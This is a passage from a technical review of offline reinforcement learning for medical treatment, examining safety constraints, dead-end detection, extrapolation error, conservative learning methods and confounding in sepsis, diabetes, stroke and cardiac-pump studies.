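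Satija and colleagues also object that constrained processes require designers to know the right limits beforehand. They ask instead for a policy that, with high probability, does at least as well as the clinicians on each objective separately, within a small tolerance. This prevents a designer's badly chosen weights from improving one objective while worsening another. However, the guarantee still applies only to averages, and it uses current practice as the standard for acceptable harm.

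A fixed safety limit may be wrong for a particular patient. Someone has to decide where to set the limit and whether a doctor may exceed it.

### Learning the limit from the records

Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, tried to infer safety limits from physicians' behaviour. They began with a sepsis policy trained on MIMIC-III without such limits. It recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.44 per cent of decisions, compared with 2.27 per cent for physicians. It changed the dose by more than 0.75 between consecutive steps in 21 per cent of decisions, compared with 2.45 per cent for physicians.

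The team first wrote a limit by hand, with a penalty of 1 for giving more than 2,000 millilitres of fluid in four hours and another 1 for a vasopressor dose above 1. The resulting policy almost stopped using vasopressors, and its highest dose was 0.0011. Since the penalty applies only to doses above 1, it gives no reason to avoid a dose of 0.2, so the drop probably came from the way the algorithm learned.

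To learn a limit instead, the researchers trained a model to imitate recorded treatment, then used it to generate treatment sequences with an unusually high total reward. They treated these sequences as violations, assuming that only a policy that ignores safety could achieve such a high reward. A second network, which took the patient's history into account, learned to assign high costs to the violations and low costs to the physicians' sequences. A policy trained with these costs never recommended more than 0.11.

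Fang and colleagues consider this more appropriate than the hand-written limit and not overly conservative. Yet the policy's highest dose for any patient is near the bottom of the typical range they give, 0.1 to 0.2. Two standard methods of estimating the policy's value also give opposite results, with one ranking it first of ten policies and the other last.

They also report a root-mean-square gap of 1.13 between the policy's vasopressor doses and the physicians', compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. The low doses, between 0 and 0.11, could not produce a gap that large, so the two analyses must use different scales or different versions of the policy.

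The method also assumes that physicians' treatment is optimal in both reward and safety, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. If physicians in the records often gave too much of a drug, the excess would fall within the learned safety limit. People no longer set the threshold by hand, but they still decide whose practice to use as the standard and what counts as a violation.

### Rewards drafted by a language model

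*medR* gives the drafting to a language model. The model receives summary statistics for the available measurements, selects seven that seem important for the disease, and writes a reward function as computer code. The researchers also ask clinicians to check the selection. The reward has this form:

R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

The potential Φ combines what the researchers call survival and confidence. The *survival* term scores how close each measurement is to a healthy range and, despite its name, contains no information about who lived. The *confidence* term reduces a measurement's weight as it ages. In the example reward for sepsis, a heart rate from 12 hours ago has 14 per cent of the weight of a new one. The potential also fades over time, to discourage long stays. The *competence* term, C(a), penalises each dose to discourage the policy from using heavy treatment to produce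 good readings.

These terms can be badly balanced, as they are in the printed example. Its potential halves every 48 hours, and the lowest vasopressor dose carries a penalty of 0.0625 per hourly step. With a discount factor of 0.99, perfect measurements at 72 hours are worth at most 0.17 when valued at the start of treatment, while three hours of the lowest dose carry a penalty of 0.19. For a patient whose illness lasts the full 72 hours, withholding the drug therefore earns a higher reward almost regardless of the drug's benefit.

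This reward has no penalty for death because its designers consider mortality too noisy a signal for judging individual decisions. The shaping theory requires the potential to be zero at death, but the reward as printed doesn't set it to zero. If neither patient received drugs, one who dies at 24 hours with a third of the full score would therefore finish with slightly more credit than one who reaches 72 hours in perfect condition.

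To choose a reward, the researchers generate 20 candidates and calculate each patient's total under each one. They then check three correlations:

- with survival and a stable SOFA score
- with how recent the measurements were
- with physiological improvement after subtracting a charge for the doses

They discard any candidate that another beats on all three criteria, then choose the remaining one closest to the best values on all three. Mortality therefore affects the selection, although it is not part of the reward. The formula for a stable SOFA score gives credit for staying within 2 points of the admission score, so even a patient who improves from 12 to 4 loses that credit.

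A high correlation with survival shows that the reward ranks recorded patients sensibly, but not that a policy trained to maximize it would help new patients. A reward that gave one point to every patient under 50 would also correlate with survival, even though no treatment could change who gets the point.

The evaluation of the finished policies doesn't close this gap. The researchers scored all the sepsis policies with a reward generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. The best *medR* policy scored −12.37, a policy trained on SOFA alone −13.12, and the clinicians −54.50. The uncertainty intervals of the two learned policies overlap, so training on SOFA, a familiar proxy, was enough to achieve most of the apparent gain over clinicians. The scores also depend on whether DeepSeek-R1's reward correctly measures good treatment. The researchers call for prospective validation and human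 oversight before any clinical use. Clinicians would have to decide, among other things, how much physiological improvement justifies a dose, which the generated code sets with a few constants.

### Finding treatments to avoid

Identifying the best treatment requires a comparison with every alternative, including those that the records barely contain. Recognising a dangerous treatment may require less. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a *dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The patient may still live for many hours after reaching it. A safe policy should therefore avoid treatments that lead there, and the formal condition is:

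if P(dead end or immediate death | s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives treatment a in state s, and λ is now a probability. If a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death at least 80 per cent of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20 per cent of the time.

Nobody can list the dead ends in advance, so the researchers use a Q-function whose only reward is −1 for death, without discounting. Its value Q_D(s, a) lies between −1 and 0. With the sign reversed, it is the lowest probability of death that remains achievable after treatment a, assuming the best possible care from then on. A policy meets the safety condition if it obeys:

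π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

At a dead end every treatment has a Q_D of −1, so this rule forbids all of them and no policy can obey it. The method can only warn clinicians before the patient reaches a dead end. A second Q-function, with a reward of +1 for recovery, provides a check. The method flags a treatment if both values fall below chosen thresholds, and it flags a state as a dead end if the medians of both values across all treatments fall below chosen thresholds.

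In the 2021 study, the method classified 12 per cent of the treatments given to terminally ill sepsis patients as reducing their chances of survival, some of them as early as 24 hours before death. The values also deteriorated markedly 4 to 8 hours before clinicians intervened. However, both findings depend on the learned Q-functions, and the records can't confirm that a patient who died would have died under every other treatment. The Q-functions also tend to overestimate how well patients will do. Fatemi and colleagues point out that this reduces false alarms but causes the method to miss more of the dangerous treatments.

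*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) introduces a successor called DistDeD, which estimates the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the average. It bases its warning on the average of the worst outcomes, known as the *conditional value at risk*. The setting α (alpha) determines what share of outcomes counts as the worst. In the team's sepsis data, DistDeD gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average than the original method and increased detection by 20 per cent.

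Part of that gain is built in, because the average of the worst outcomes can never be better than the average of all outcomes. With the same thresholds, the newer method is therefore bound to be more pessimistic. Suppose 10 per cent of patients die after a treatment, with death again scored −1 and survival 0. The ordinary average is −0.1. With α at 0.5 the score falls to −0.2, and with α at 0.1 it falls to −1, the same score as certain death. A low α therefore gives earlier warnings but also flags many patients who would recover.

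Hospitals would have to choose α and the thresholds by deciding how many false alarms an earlier warning is worth. Clinicians would also have to choose the alternative treatment, because the method doesn't recommend one. If a false dead-end warning leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who could have recovered, the patient's death will appear to confirm the warning.

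## Why does the program overrate treatments that the records rarely contain?

Dead-end warnings and most of the policies described so far depend on estimated Q-values, which are least reliable for treatments that few patients received. The program picks the treatment with the highest estimate, so it tends to choose the ones it has the least evidence about. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the underlying problem *extrapolation error*, meaning error in the Q-values of treatments that the records rarely or never show in a given state.

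### From four lucky patients to a wrong policy

In an invented example, 1,000 patients in the same state received a common treatment and 700 survived. Four others in that state received a rare treatment, and all four survived. The estimated chances of survival are 0.70 and 1.00, so a *greedy* rule, which always chooses the treatment with the highest Q-value, recommends the rare treatment for everyone in that state.

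Suppose the rare treatment saves only 60 per cent of patients. All four recorded patients would still survive 13 per cent of the time. Sepsis policies often choose among 25 treatments. If ten of them are equally rare and no better, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one has a perfect record, and the greedy rule will then choose one that does. Estimates that are too low by chance do less harm, because the program passes over those treatments. Taking the maximum therefore turns random errors in both directions into a consistent overestimate.

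The Bellman equation then carries the error back to earlier decisions. Suppose the previous step offers treatments X and Y, each with thousands of records. X takes half the patients to the state just described and half to a state where 80 per cent survive. Y leads to 76 per cent survival overall. If patients later receive the common treatment, X is worth 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.75, so Y is slightly better. With the inflated value, however:

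Q(X) = 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90

The program now recommends X, followed by the rare treatment where it applies, and predicts 90 per cent survival. Actual survival would be 70 per cent, which is worse than with Y. A clinician who checked the first recommendation against the records would find that X is well documented, and would see no sign that the recommendation depends on the four patients.

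A neural network adds to the problem because it produces a Q-value even for a treatment that nobody in that state received. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this value can be arbitrarily wrong if the records contain nothing similar. They describe two further causes. A handful of recorded outcomes can misrepresent where a treatment leads, and training minimises the average error over all records, so the network fits rare treatments less closely than common ones.

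Their experiments used a simulated hopping robot. One program learned to control it by trial and error, while a second, with the same algorithm, learned from the first one's data without ever acting. The second program did much worse in every trial, although both had learned from the same million steps. When the data came from a fully trained expert, the second program soon began to favour actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn. Gottesman and colleagues' policies probably made the same kind of error when they recommended minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients.

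### Subtracting a penalty for thin data

A simple remedy is to lower each estimate by an amount that depends on n, the number of patients behind it. Random error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a designer might subtract exactly that:

Common treatment: 0.70 − 1/√1000 = 0.67

Rare treatment: 1.00 − 1/√4 = 0.50

The full penalty reverses the program's choice. With half the penalty, the rare treatment scores 0.75 and the other 0.68, so the program recommends the rare treatment again. Preventing this takes at least 64 per cent of the full penalty, but a designer who doesn't know the true survival rates can't work that out.

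Too large a penalty makes the program underrate rare treatments. Suppose the rare treatment saved 80 per cent of patients and the records reflected this accurately. The full penalty would still stop the program from recommending it until 58 patients had received it. If the treatment saved 72 per cent, only slightly more than the common treatment, the number would be 376. The smaller a treatment's advantage, the more often clinicians must have used it before the program will recommend it.

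The AI Clinician used a cruder rule that dropped transitions occurring fewer than five times. This would have excluded the four lucky patients but could have kept a group of five. Both rules require counting similar patients, which becomes difficult when the state consists of dozens of continuous measurements. Researchers have therefore developed several other ways to keep a policy close to the treatments in the records.

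### Four ways to stay close to the records

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) removes rarely used treatments from the program's options. The original version, for continuous doses, trains a second network to propose doses like those in the records and chooses among its proposals. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted it to a fixed list of actions. A network G estimates how often clinicians gave each treatment in state s, and the program may choose treatment a only if:

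G(a | s) / (highest G in state s) > τ

The threshold τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose clinicians gave four treatments with frequencies of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Dividing each by 0.60, the largest, gives 1, 0.50, 0.13 and 0.03, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps the first two. The program then picks whichever of these has the higher Q-value. The same restriction applies inside the Bellman update, so an excluded treatment can't inflate the values of earlier states. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 1 makes the program imitate the clinicians.

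This threshold depends on the share of patients who received each treatment, not the number. If the records contain only ten patients in this state, BCQ keeps the second treatment even though its 30 per cent represents just three people. If they contain 10,000, BCQ still excludes the treatment given to 2 per cent, even though those 200 people are enough for a reasonable estimate.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps every treatment available but lowers the Q-values of those that clinicians seldom chose. Training minimises this sum:

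α × (average Q under μ − average Q under the clinicians' choices) + ½ × average squared Bellman error

The Bellman error is the gap between a Q-value and the value implied by the next step. The distribution μ (mu) gives more weight to treatments with high Q-values, so those that look best receive the most downward pressure. The setting α now controls the strength of the penalty. For a single state with a separate Q-value for each treatment and a fixed μ, calculus gives the solution:

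Q(a) = target(a) − α × (μ(a) / π_b(a) − 1)

The target is the value without the penalty, and π_b(a) is the share of patients to whom clinicians gave treatment a. If μ is spread evenly over the four treatments above and α is 0.02, CQL raises the first two Q-values by 0.012 and 0.003 and lowers the other two by 0.043 and 0.23. This penalty also depends on shares, so it is the same whether 2 per cent is four patients or four hundred.

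*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids estimating the value of unrecorded treatments during learning. IQL replaces the maximum over all treatments in the next state with a value V(s), which it fits only to treatments that patients received, by minimising the average of:

|η − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)]| × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

The square bracket is again 1 or 0. When η (eta) is 0.5, V is the average Q-value of the recorded treatments, and as η approaches 1, V approaches the highest of those Q-values. In the example with four lucky patients, η = 0.9 gives a V of 0.71, compared with a maximum of 1.00. Raising η to 0.99 increases V to 0.79, so some of the overestimation returns.

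The algorithm fits its Q-values to r + γV(s′). It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded decisions, weighting each one by exp(β(Q − V)) so that better-than-usual decisions count for more. With η at 0.9 and β at 3, the policy would give the rare treatment about 1 per cent of the time, up from 0.4 per cent in the records.

*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), the method that Satija and colleagues extended to several objectives, uses the clinicians' policy as a fallback:

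π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) if fewer than N recorded patients in state s received a

All the remaining probability goes to the well-recorded treatment with the highest Q-value. Suppose the records contain 1,000 patients in the state with the four treatments, and N is 50. Only the fourth treatment, which 20 patients received, is too rare. The new policy still gives it 2 per cent of the time, and gives whichever of the other three has the highest Q-value the other 98 per cent. No hospital would pick patients at random to receive the rare treatment, so in practice the program would have to leave such cases to the clinician.

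SPIBB's guarantee is like the one Satija and colleagues sought, but for a single objective. It assumes a table of states in which someone can count patients. Fujimoto and colleagues left SPIBB out of their 2019 benchmark because its neural-network version lacked a complete procedure for approximating these counts.

That benchmark, on Atari video games, used ten million recorded steps from one partly trained program that took some of its actions at random. Many of the offline methods did worse than the program that produced the data. BCQ did best. It matched or exceeded the program's performance with the random actions removed, and the team compares its behaviour to robust imitation. Much of its gain may therefore have come from removing those random actions. Clinicians' treatment varies for other reasons, and some of that variation reflects good judgement.

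### When caution copies clinical inertia

The most common treatment in medical records may be a mistake. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in an early medical application of CQL, using records of 1.3 million outpatient visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, the doctor could leave treatment unchanged, adjust a dose or start one of ten kinds of drug. Doctors left treatment unchanged at 64 per cent of visits and chose the rarest option at 0.01 per cent.

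Doctors left treatment unchanged in 51 per cent of visits even when HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was above the 7 per cent target. The researchers suggest this may reflect *clinical inertia*, in which doctors fail to step up treatment because they lack time or expertise.

DDQN, a version of ordinary Q-learning, agreed with the doctors in only 1.5 per cent of visits, while CQL with α set to 1 agreed in 62.5 per cent. But among visits with HbA1c above target, CQL stepped up treatment in 37.8 per cent, slightly less often than the doctors did (40.3 per cent). The penalty prevented wild recommendations, but CQL still reproduced the doctors' tendency to leave treatment unchanged when HbA1c was too high. Lowering α to 0.1 increased the share of these visits in which CQL stepped up treatment to 57.5 per cent.

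The team's solution was to resample the training data. With the strongest resampling, which made each treatment appear equally often, the program stepped up treatment in 76.1 per cent of visits above target. The program's estimated return rose from 3.65 to 5.72, compared with −6.74 for the doctors.

This remedy has a serious weakness, because it removes most of CQL's penalty on the rarest treatment without making the estimate any more reliable. That treatment occurred in roughly 130 visits, and resampling increased its share of the data 776-fold, as if it had occurred in 100,000. The penalty shrinks because it depends on that share, but the copied visits contain no new information about patients.

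Resampling may have made CQL less safe. One of the study's safety rules forbids starting sulphonylureas, drugs that can cause dangerously low blood sugar, in patients over 70. CQL obeyed this rule 98.7 per cent of the time before resampling and 93.1 per cent afterwards, no better than DDQN.

Nambiar and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III. The most common action was the lowest dose category for both fluids and vasopressors, and resampling shifted the policy towards higher doses. The estimated return, on a scale from −1 to +1, rose from 0.175 to 0.210, but the standard deviations across three runs were 0.018 and 0.035. In diabetes, the HbA1c target gives some reason to think doctors were undertreating patients. Sepsis has no comparable target, so a policy that favours higher doses could be correcting inertia or overtreating patients.

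### Guarding the patient's path as well as the treatment

A treatment choice may be common on each day of an illness even though few patients received it every day. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained CQL to choose daily steroid doses using 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV. It excluded patients with no record of steroid treatment, so its data contain many days without steroids but few, if any, whole stays without them. CQL penalises choices that are rare in the data. Withholding steroids is common on any single day, so the penalty would not prevent a policy from withholding them day after day. The learned policy gave steroids less often than clinicians did at every step. On the first day, it gave them to 55 per cent of patients, while clinicians gave them to 63 per cent.

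Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, object that CQL restrains treatments but not the patient states they lead to. Their method, OGSRL, adds a *guardian*, a classifier that identifies whether a combination of patient state and treatment lies in a region with enough records. The program learns in a simulator based on past patients, with a limit on how often it may leave that region. Further limits aim to keep oxygen saturation at or above 92 per cent and urine output at or above 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

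The team tested OGSRL on 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, using 13 patient features and continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor. The reward at each step was 1 divided by the SOFA score. The seven comparison methods included CQL, a variant from Nambiar and colleagues, and versions of OGSRL without the guardian or the safety limits. These are the main results:

| Policy | Mean total reward | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
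|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 73.5 | – | 6.32% |
| CQL | 93.3 | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| CQL with guardian | 110.3 | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| Simulator-trained, safety limits only | 7.7 | near 0% | not available |
| Simulator-trained, guardian only | 112.3 | 57.1% | 2.32% |
| OGSRL (guardian and safety limits) | 111.0 | 54.9% | 1.38% |

The guardian greatly improved the policies trained in the simulator. Without it, they almost never agreed with clinicians and earned about a tenth of the clinicians' reward. Its effect on CQL was less clear, because both reward and estimated mortality rose. The design of the reward may partly explain this, since the reward increases little when the sickest patients improve. Lowering a SOFA score from 12 to 6 adds only 0.08 per step, compared with 0.5 for lowering it from 2 to 1.

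Yan and colleagues report that their policy reduced estimated mortality by 78 per cent, from 6.32 to 1.38 per cent. No patient received treatment under the policy. The lower figure is the share of simulated patients who died before the simulation ended. The simulator predicts what happens next from similar patients in the records, and the team used this approach both to train the policy and to estimate its mortality. If the simulator overestimates a treatment's benefit, the policy can learn to favour that treatment, and the evaluation will count too few deaths.

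*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses much less data, from 379 patients whose failing hearts needed support from a small pump. Clinicians *wean* a patient from the pump by gradually lowering its level while checking that circulation remains stable. The records contain few unstable patients at low pump levels, so they provide little evidence about what happens when weaning goes wrong.

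The team's algorithm, CORMPO, subtracts this amount from the reward at each step:

λ × (threshold − log density)

The density measures how many recorded combinations of patient state and pump level lie nearby, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the density exceeds the threshold, the bracket becomes negative, so the policy receives a bonus for choices that are common in the records, whether or not they help the patient. The reward also includes terms for stable circulation, gradual changes and lowering the pump level when the patient is stable.

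Tumay and colleagues compared CORMPO with plain imitation of clinicians and three earlier reinforcement-learning methods in simulated six-hour runs. CORMPO's average circulation score, which covers blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength, was 0.687, compared with 0.557 for clinicians and 0.530 for the best alternative. The paper reports a 28 per cent gain over that alternative, but the spreads, 0.106 and 0.152, are large compared with the difference. CORMPO also made far fewer abrupt changes to the pump level than clinicians. Imitation had the best weaning score, 0.345 against CORMPO's 0.173, but a circulation score of only 0.175.

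All these scores come from a *digital twin*, a neural network that the team trained to predict how patients would respond. The researchers designed the measures of stability and weaning themselves and still plan to have intensive-care doctors review them. Abiomed, which makes such pumps, funded part of the work and employs one of the researchers.

### Well recorded does not mean safe

A guardian or density penalty allows any treatment that clinicians gave often, even a harmful one. Suppose a hospital gave too much fluid to 1,000 patients and 650 survived, when 700 would have survived with less. If almost nobody received less, a sufficiently cautious method will keep recommending too much. Yan and colleagues added their safety limits partly because the records may contain unsafe treatment. But those limits cover only oxygen and urine output, so a treatment could satisfy both and still cause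 other harm.

Making the method less cautious allows it to depart from bad practice, but also makes it more likely to choose treatments that it overrates by chance. A treatment may be rare because it is dangerous, because it is new, or because few doctors thought of it, and its frequency doesn't indicate which. With enough caution, BCQ, CQL and SPIBB all come close to copying the clinicians. Researchers therefore have to decide how much departure to allow, and they usually choose the setting with the highest estimated return, as Nambiar and colleagues did. But those estimates are least reliable for the policies that differ most from the records.

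Even when a policy is learned cautiously, the estimate of its value can be too high. In the steroid study, the reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6 per cent of the MIMIC-IV patients died, so this part of the reward averages about 0.23 per patient. An alternative version of the reward added at most 0.15 per day for improvements in SOFA and blood sugar. Even if every patient had earned that maximum on all seven days, the average would be below 1.3. Yet Zhang and colleagues estimated the value of the clinicians' policy at 1.84 and of the CQL policy at 1.94. They used a separate Q-function for this evaluation, without CQL's penalty, so the penalty that made the learned policy cautious did not limit the estimate of its value.

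More records would reduce extrapolation error, but not the bias that arises because doctors treat sicker patients differently. CQL hardly penalises the Q-value of a common treatment, even if that value is very biased. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot remove this bias.

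## When does an apparent improvement only reflect how sick the patients were?

Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, so comparing treated and untreated patients mixes the effect of a treatment with the effect of the illness that led the doctor to prescribe it. Epidemiologists call this bias *confounding by indication*. It can make a useful treatment look harmful or, over a series of decisions, make a useless treatment look effective.

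### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

In this invented example, doctors treat 80 of 100 severely ill patients and 20 of 100 mildly ill ones:

| Patients | Treated | Survivors among treated | Untreated | Survivors among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| All | 100 | 59 (59%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |

The treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones. Yet treated patients survive less often overall than untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were severely ill before treatment.

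If the state includes severity, the program compares patients of the same severity and correctly recommends treatment. If the database doesn't record severity, all 200 patients fall into one state, with Q-values of 0.59 for treatment and 0.80 for withholding it, so the program recommends withholding treatment from everyone. It predicts that 160 patients would survive, but 130 would, nine fewer than under the doctors' current practice and 15 fewer than if everyone were treated.

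Neither more data nor conservative learning would help. With 200,000 patients in the same proportions, the two survival rates would still be 59 and 80 per cent. Each option has the same number of patients, so a penalty for sparse data would lower both Q-values equally.

A fair comparison requires the records to contain every common cause of treatment and outcome, at every decision. Statisticians call this assumption *sequential ignorability*. Formally, among patients with the same recorded history, a doctor's choice of treatment must be independent of how each patient would fare under every possible treatment. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) argue in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that records of ordinary care almost always violate it. Clinicians act on what they see and on conversations with patients, and little of this reaches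 the database. Many emergency patients also have no earlier record at the hospital. Undiagnosed heart failure, for instance, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, delay the antibiotics as a result, and make the sepsis more dangerous.

Researchers cannot tell from the records whether the assumption holds. In the example, the 200 patients look alike in a database that omits severity, and nothing in it shows that doctors could tell them apart.

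### How much hidden severity would overturn a result?

Researchers who can't rule out hidden causes can still calculate how strong those causes would have to be to change a conclusion. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. In the example, an analyst who knows the severity can correct the comparison by weighting each treated patient by 1 divided by the probability of treatment. That gives a weight of 1.25 to a severe patient (1/0.8) and 5 to a mild one (1/0.2), so the estimated survival if everyone received the treatment is:

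(40 × 1.25 + 19 × 5) / 200 = 72.5%

An analyst who doesn't know the severity sees only that half the patients received treatment, and so gives every treated patient a weight of 2. The estimate then stays at 59 per cent.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use a model that limits how far hidden information can change the odds of treatment:

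1/Λ ≤ (odds given the record and the hidden cause) / (odds given the record alone) ≤ Λ

If Λ (capital lambda) is 1, hidden causes have no influence. In the example, the odds of treatment are 1 given the record alone, 4 for a severe patient and ¼ for a mild one, so the true Λ is 4. Each assumed value of Λ restricts the possible weights, and the analyst can search for the weights that give the lowest and highest survival:

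| Assumed Λ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 80% |
| 2 | 44–69% | 70–85% |
| 4 | 37–74% | 50–88% |

A Λ of 2 sets the limit too low, so the ranges don't overlap and withholding treatment wrongly seems better even in the worst case. With Λ at 4, the ranges contain the true values (72.5 and 65 per cent) but overlap so much that the analyst can't rank the options. The right limit can't be determined from the records, so someone who knows how doctors made these decisions has to judge it.

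### Why the bounds widen over a long illness

Hidden causes are a much bigger problem when they affect many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect. Half the patients are robust and will survive, and the rest are frail and will die. Doctors can see who is robust and treat those patients slightly more often. The team measures the strength of this preference with Γ (gamma), the largest ratio between the odds of treatment for two patients with the same record.

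If Γ is 2, a robust patient has a 59 per cent chance of treatment at each decision and a frail one 41 per cent. Survival is then 59 per cent among patients treated at one decision, 85 per cent among those treated at five in a row, and 97 per cent among those treated at ten. Only 3 per cent of patients who went untreated all ten times survive. Even with unlimited data, a standard evaluation would estimate that constant treatment saves nearly everyone, although 50 per cent would survive whether patients were always treated or never treated.

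Because of this growth, Namkoong and colleagues calculate useful bounds only when hidden causes affect a single, known decision. They tested the method in a sepsis simulator where doctors' first choice about antibiotics depended on an unrecorded factor, with Γ set to 5, and later choices depended only on recorded information. The bounds correctly ranked immediate antibiotics above no antibiotics for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method supported that ranking only up to 1.75, so it would have been inconclusive at the true value of 5.

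The restriction to one decision may suit antibiotics given on arrival, after which staff follow a protocol, but it doesn't suit vasopressors, which clinicians adjust repeatedly while watching the patient.

Kallus and Zhou allow hidden causes to affect every decision but assume that earlier treatment doesn't influence those causes. A patient's income would qualify, as would a new chance event at each step. An unrecorded sign of poor circulation, such as mottled skin, wouldn't qualify, because fluids and vasopressors can change it. Without this assumption, they write, the bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative". They tested their bounds only on a random walk and a grid of nine squares.

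Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, extended this approach to large sets of measurements, again assuming that hidden causes don't carry over from one step to the next. In a simplified model, they derived an upper limit on the gap between the ordinary estimate of a policy's value and the worst case. If the effect of a change in the patient's condition fades over time, the limit grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the effect stays constant, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the limit, and if the effect grows, the limit grows exponentially. The strength of hidden confounding matters less, since raising Λ from 2 to 4 only doubles the limit.

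The team then applied the method to sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with a reward of +1 for leaving hospital, −1 for death and a horizon of 11 steps. Under the usual assumption of no hidden causes, the learned policy had a strongly positive value for most patients. With Λ at 2, its average value in the worst case was slightly below zero. A Λ of 2 is a modest allowance for hidden information, under which a patient whose record implies a 50 per cent chance of treatment could really have had any chance from 33 to 67 per cent.

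Bruns-Smith and Zhou also trained a policy to do as well as possible in the worst case. Its average value stayed above zero with Λ at 2, but its values were mostly negative with Λ at 3. Protecting against hidden confounding did not make treatment gentler. As Λ rose from 1 to 2.5, the policy left many more patients untreated but also gave more than ten times as many both fluids and vasopressors.

The bounds contain some error. A patient who dies scores −1, and no policy can do worse than that. But with Λ at 2, about 1,600 patients had a worst-case value of −1 or lower under the ordinary policy, and with Λ at 3, many values under the robust policy fell below −1. The negative average doesn't show that the policy would harm patients, but an analysis that assumes no hidden causes can't show that it would help them unless there is good reason to believe Λ is well below 2.

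### An apparent improvement in stroke treatment

Severity recorded in the data can also cause confounding if the learning method adjusts for it poorly. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, investigated this in a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients from 20 large hospitals. The main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted after a guideline change in April 2018.

The program made two decisions for each patient, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. It chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent blood clots, with or without a statin, which lowers cholesterol. The most common option, two antiplatelet drugs, accounted for 58.9 per cent of prescriptions, and the rarest for 1.7 per cent. The state had 421 features. The outcome was the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

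Rhee tested five families of algorithm: CQL, BCQ, IQL, plain imitation of doctors, and a decision transformer. A decision transformer is a neural network that predicts the next treatment from the patient's history and a desired return. When all five used the same reward, none showed an improvement over doctors. Rhee studied 14 reward designs in all, but ran the main comparison of rewards only with CQL.

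The standard reward subtracted one-sixth of the final Rankin score, subtracted another 0.3 for death and added 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. It also included early changes in stroke severity, although about 80 per cent of patients lacked that measurement. Another version subtracted 0.2 if the patient deteriorated markedly within 72 hours.

To remove the influence of initial severity, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's final score without using the treatments. The adjusted reward was based on the difference between the actual score and this prediction, which explained 70 per cent of the variation in scores. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early deterioration in the same way. The table gives the estimated value of the learned policy minus that of the doctors' policy, calculated with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which fits a separate Q-function to a fixed policy:

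| Reward | Estimated improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| Standard, plus early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Adjusted final score | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
| Adjusted final score, unadjusted early deterioration | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| Both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| One-year score, unadjusted | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
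| One-year score, adjusted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

The most favourable three-month result was +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). After both adjustments, it fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291). Rhee repeated the comparison with one-year outcomes in 35,744 patients from the same registry, and the improvement again disappeared.

Even the unadjusted improvements were tiny. One point on the Rankin Scale corresponds to 0.167, so +0.0101 is only 0.06 of a point. Rhee takes a whole point as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Across about 450 training runs, the programs' own Q-values overstated the improvement by a factor of 5 to 131 compared with FQE. Reweighting patients was not a practical alternative for evaluation, because the effective sample size was only about 94 patients.

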